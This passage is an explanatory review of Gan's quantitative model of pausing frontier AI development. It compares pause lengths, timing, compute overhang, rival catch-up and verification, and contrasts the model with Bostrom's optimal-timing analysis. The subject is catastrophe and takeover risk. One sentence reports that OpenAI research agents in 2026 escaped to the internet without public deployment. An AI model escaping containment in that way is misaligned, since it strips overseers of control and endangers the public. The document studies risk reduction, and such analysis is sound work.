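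Slowing down can do harm. Suppose a model adds 1 point of danger for each month in use, and moving to its successor adds 6 points. A developer who takes six months to move accumulates 12 points, and one who takes a year accumulates 18. The slower schedule is safer only if the extra six months of research cut its total by more than a third.

Gan writes the danger per month as

(h + k × v) × exp(−S),

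where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability is rising. S stands for everything that safety research has taught so far. During a pause v is zero, h stays, and S keeps growing. Each 0.69 added to S halves the danger from the current model and from every later one. The monthly figures add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to a total of 1.39.

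### An 18-month takeoff

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project. The takeoff begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leading developer halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up.

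Gan adds that compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Because better AI speeds up research, the first half of the rise in capability takes 15 months and the rest takes only three. Gan assigns three quarters of the danger to those last three months. One month at the level of danger reached by the end would bring a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

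The productivity of safety research is the least certain input. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict government limits on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan treats those limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause and infers that one month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this, and Gan says that his numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates. He also cites much lower figures for the overall risk, including a forecasting group's 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent.

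With these inputs, a pause of d months at the start of the takeoff leaves a total danger of

1.39 × exp(−m × d) + 0.00235 × (1 − exp(−m × d))/m,

where m is the monthly growth of S during the pause. The part before the plus sign is the danger still to come, reduced by what researchers have learned. The rest is the danger of waiting, which is tiny at this point because the model in use is still fairly weak.

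m depends on what the developer does with the idle research compute. If it all goes to safety research, m is about 0.186. If every chip serves customers, as in the temporary halt that Lifland and colleagues proposed, m is about 0.043. In that case m stays above zero because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, such as what developers learn by studying the models customers are using. The table gives the chance of catastrophe that remains if the developer then repeats its original path at its original pace.

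| Length of pause | Research compute goes to safety | All compute serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 weeks | 66% | 73% |
| 3 months | 55% | 71% |
| 6 months | 37% | 66% |
| 12 months | 15% | 57% |

Anthropic also delayed its pretraining by at least six weeks, but the 66 per cent does not apply, because the company did not stop all its capability research.

The gap between the columns is the paper's strongest practical result. Gan repeated the comparison with ten versions of his assumptions about safety research, including one in which it is only a quarter as productive. Across these versions, a year's pause spent on safety research lowered the risk by 21 to 68 percentage points, while a year spent only serving customers lowered it by 6 to 17. The customers-only pause is easier to inspect, but in Gan's scenario, safety research that also advances capability does limited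 harm. When he assumed that safety compute advanced capability at a fifth of the normal rate, the safety pause lowered the risk by 49 points instead of 55.

### Learn, then replay

Gan's main proposal is more extreme. It is meant to never let the combined danger from all companies exceed about 4.9 per cent a month, and to delay no stage of the takeoff by more than 12 months, so that the rival does not overtake. A regulator would have to promise both before knowing how productive safety research is.

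Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all compute goes to safety and research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12, so no plan can keep both promises if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

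Under "learn, then replay", the developer uses all its compute for safety research for the first 12 months, while capability stands still. It then repeats the path it would have followed at full speed, a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so a developer that once used 50 of its 100 units for capability research now has 400 and needs only an eighth of them for the same work. Its compute keeps growing at the old rate, so an eighth is enough at every later stage too. The other seven eighths stay on safety research until month 30.

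This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's fitted value. It leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe at that minimum and a 2 per cent chance at the fitted value. If safety research is between 57 and 69 per cent as productive as the fitted value, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor prove that none exists.

Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, but Gan puts the loss at only 13 per cent of the value of five years of services, because AI is worth so much more to customers at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning. He does not weight the services by the chance of survival, though. At full speed, customers would enjoy their five years of services only if there were no catastrophe, and in his scenario the chance of a catastrophe is one in four.

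The loss also depends on how much the regulator knows beforehand. If a regulator could be sure that research productivity matched the fitted value, the plan that loses the least would need only 7.5 months of learning. The developer would use 21 per cent of its compute for capability research, 40 per cent for safety and 39 per cent for customers. That plan loses about 4 per cent of five-year services and leaves an 8 per cent risk. If the takeoff would take 36 months at full speed, the original plan loses 43 per cent of five-year services, because customers have to wait four years.

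Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the developer does. A real company pays for many of its chips with money from customers and investors, which might not last through 30 months without sales. A government could pay instead, but the plan would then depend on its budget.

### Pausing early or late

In Gan's basic scenario, it is a mistake to wait and pause just before the last three months, even though most of the danger comes then. Each month of pause reduces the danger still to come, but adds the state hazard of the model already in use. The net gain from a short pause is about m × A − w per month, where A is the danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of standing still. The table applies this formula to pauses that begin at different times. Its last three columns use the same units as the total danger, which is 1.39 at full speed.

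| Month the pause begins | Monthly danger of waiting | Net gain, safety research | Net gain, customers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.051 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| 17 | 0.183 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

By month 17 the model in use is so dangerous, and so little of the development path remains, that another month of learning cannot make up for another month of exposure to it. A developer would then be safer finishing than pausing, and safer still switching the model off, if it could. Gan does not consider switching it off, because his pauses stop research but leave the model in use.

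A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons learned from weak models also lose much of their value for strong ones. Gan tried a case in which research became three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of early knowledge went out of date. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moved from the start of the takeoff to month 9. A month of research at that point adds about 39 per cent more to protection at the end of the takeoff than a month at the start, and only about 6 per cent of the total danger has passed. Pausing at month 9 cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start.

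That is a small benefit from waiting, and either condition alone produced almost none. A monthly cap on danger narrows the choice further, because a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach.

### The overhang argument

A leading objection to pausing also concerns the compute that piles up during a pause. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project fears that if countries agree to leave many of their chips idle, AI could advance extremely quickly when the agreement lapses. Bostrom lists this "compute overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire.

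Gan and those who worry about an overhang agree that a year's pause leaves the developer with four times as much compute. In "learn, then replay", the developer uses an eighth of that total for capability research and moves at its old pace. If it uses its usual half instead, it restarts at twice its old speed, because Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. The takeoff then takes about 11 months from the restart instead of 18. After a three-year pause, by the same formula, it takes less than four months.

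Under Gan's formula, a fast restart looks fairly harmless, and in one case helpful. Step hazard depends only on how far capability rises, and a developer that moves faster spends less time with each dangerous model. If safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points, because the developer would get through the later stages sooner. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise that chance.

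But a faster step may also be more dangerous, since people have less time to notice that a new model is behaving badly. Gan accepts that his result fails if step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. Suppose his formula is changed so that the danger of each step doubles when the developer takes it twice as fast. A fast restart then adds about 0.29 to the total danger, more than the 0.17 the pause avoided. A year's pause with no learning would therefore raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 per cent.

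If safety research works, a fast restart is a mistake even with Gan's original formula, because researchers have fewer months to learn between the restart and the most dangerous models. After a year's pause for safety research, the remaining risk is 20 per cent if the developer restarts fast, with half its compute, and 15 per cent if it repeats its old pace. After a customers-only pause, the figures are 63 and 57 per cent.

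So a slow restart is usually better on either view, and the main disagreement is about whether anyone can enforce it. Gan assumes the developer follows the rule. But for 18 months it would have to keep capability research at an eighth of its compute, knowing that raising the share to a half would double its speed. Its rival would be close behind, and its investors would have gone a year without revenue. Inspectors would also have to separate safety research from capability research, which Gan concedes is harder than detecting compute or telling training from serving customers.

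Governments could reduce the problem by also limiting the growth of compute. With no growth there is no overhang, and the developer would need half its compute, as before, to repeat its old path. Gan's replay would still come fairly close to the best possible plan. In a simpler case he considers, where all the danger is state hazard, the replay needs safety research to be 3 per cent more productive than the theoretical minimum when compute doubles every six months, and about 17 per cent more productive when compute does not grow. But a country that froze its own compute while its rival kept building would shorten its lead.

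### A rival that keeps working

In this paper, Gan uses a fixed limit of 12 months instead of modeling a rival. His companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a second country that starts six months behind.

That country needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice its original lag, because much of its progress comes from copying. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own research. Let u be the progress it gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes itself, at the moment the leader halts. If both countries were moving at the same steady speed, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

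(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

This factor is 2 when u is 3.9, meaning that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and 1 when the follower copies nothing. A leader that overestimates how much its rival depends on it will therefore also overestimate how long it can pause. In the fuller calculation, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 per cent if both do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7 per cent. But that figure holds only if the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect the rest of the world. If the other country still has to complete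 its own takeoff, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent.

A joint pause also becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing while both countries wait, so a follower that secretly resumed research would need less time to reach the level where the leader stopped. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the cheating would be in time at first but too late a year afterwards. Waiting itself reduces the leader's ability to respond, as the Joint Chiefs feared in Cuba.

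Gan also calculates how long the two governments would find it worthwhile to pay for enough monitoring. With his example values, the agreement can last about 19 months, or more than 25 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. He acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, so the direction of these effects is more useful than the exact durations.

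Even the shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance for military purposes. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first because it would restart with an enormous stock of compute. This overhang makes a restart dangerous, but it also discourages cheating.

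### Reaching the harbour quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that the best course in many of his scenarios is to move fast until AI reaches general human-level ability (AGI), then pause briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

He judges the timing only by the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest calculation, people have on average 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

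(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That number mostly reflects how much the method leaves out. Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of immediate death in return for a small chance of living for centuries, so Bostrom's later versions give less weight to additional years in a very long life. They also let safety research lower the risk over time. In these versions, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when research makes slow but steady progress, because rapid progress soon makes a launch safe enough, while waiting does little to reduce the risk if progress is negligible.

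The pause belongs near the end of development because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, then diminishing returns. A pause of months or a few years captures most of the benefit. In several of his scenarios, speeding up development beforehand is worthwhile because it brings this stage sooner.

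Bostrom and Gan give different advice partly because they differ on when an AI system is dangerous. In Bostrom's calculations, any catastrophe happens when people launch the system, so while they hold it back they face only ordinary deaths and the world's other dangers. In Gan's, a powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, including inside the company, so every month spent with a nearly finished system adds risk. The escapes from OpenAI's research systems in 2026 support Gan on this point, since those agents reached the internet without anyone deploying them to the public. A late pause is therefore much safer if the developer can tightly control the system, or leave it switched off except for supervised tests.

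The choice of whose interests count matters at least as much. Bostrom planned a second analysis based on minimising existential risk, but he left it out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and says in the online posting that he may never write it. He showed in 2003 that when future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. A government that cares about those generations therefore cannot settle how long to wait from his 2026 results.

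Bostrom also considers a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is. It runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. These tests identify very dangerous systems well but distinguish poorly between less dangerous ones. If a system is equally likely to carry an 80 or a 20 per cent risk, one pass raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50 to 80 per cent. If the two possible risks are 20 and 10 per cent, one pass raises that chance only to 53 per cent. Even so, the developer does better by launching sooner after passes and later after failures than by fixing a date in advance.

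Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a different setting, in which a society does not know how it will learn about a technology's dangers. According to Gan, their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee in that setting. Gan's own plan fixes the length of the learning period beforehand, so that the rival never gains more than the permitted year. A developer that slowed down whenever the danger reached the cap could not promise that. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as expected, that developer would run 25 to 33 months late, depending on how Gan adjusts the danger of the AI models to match.
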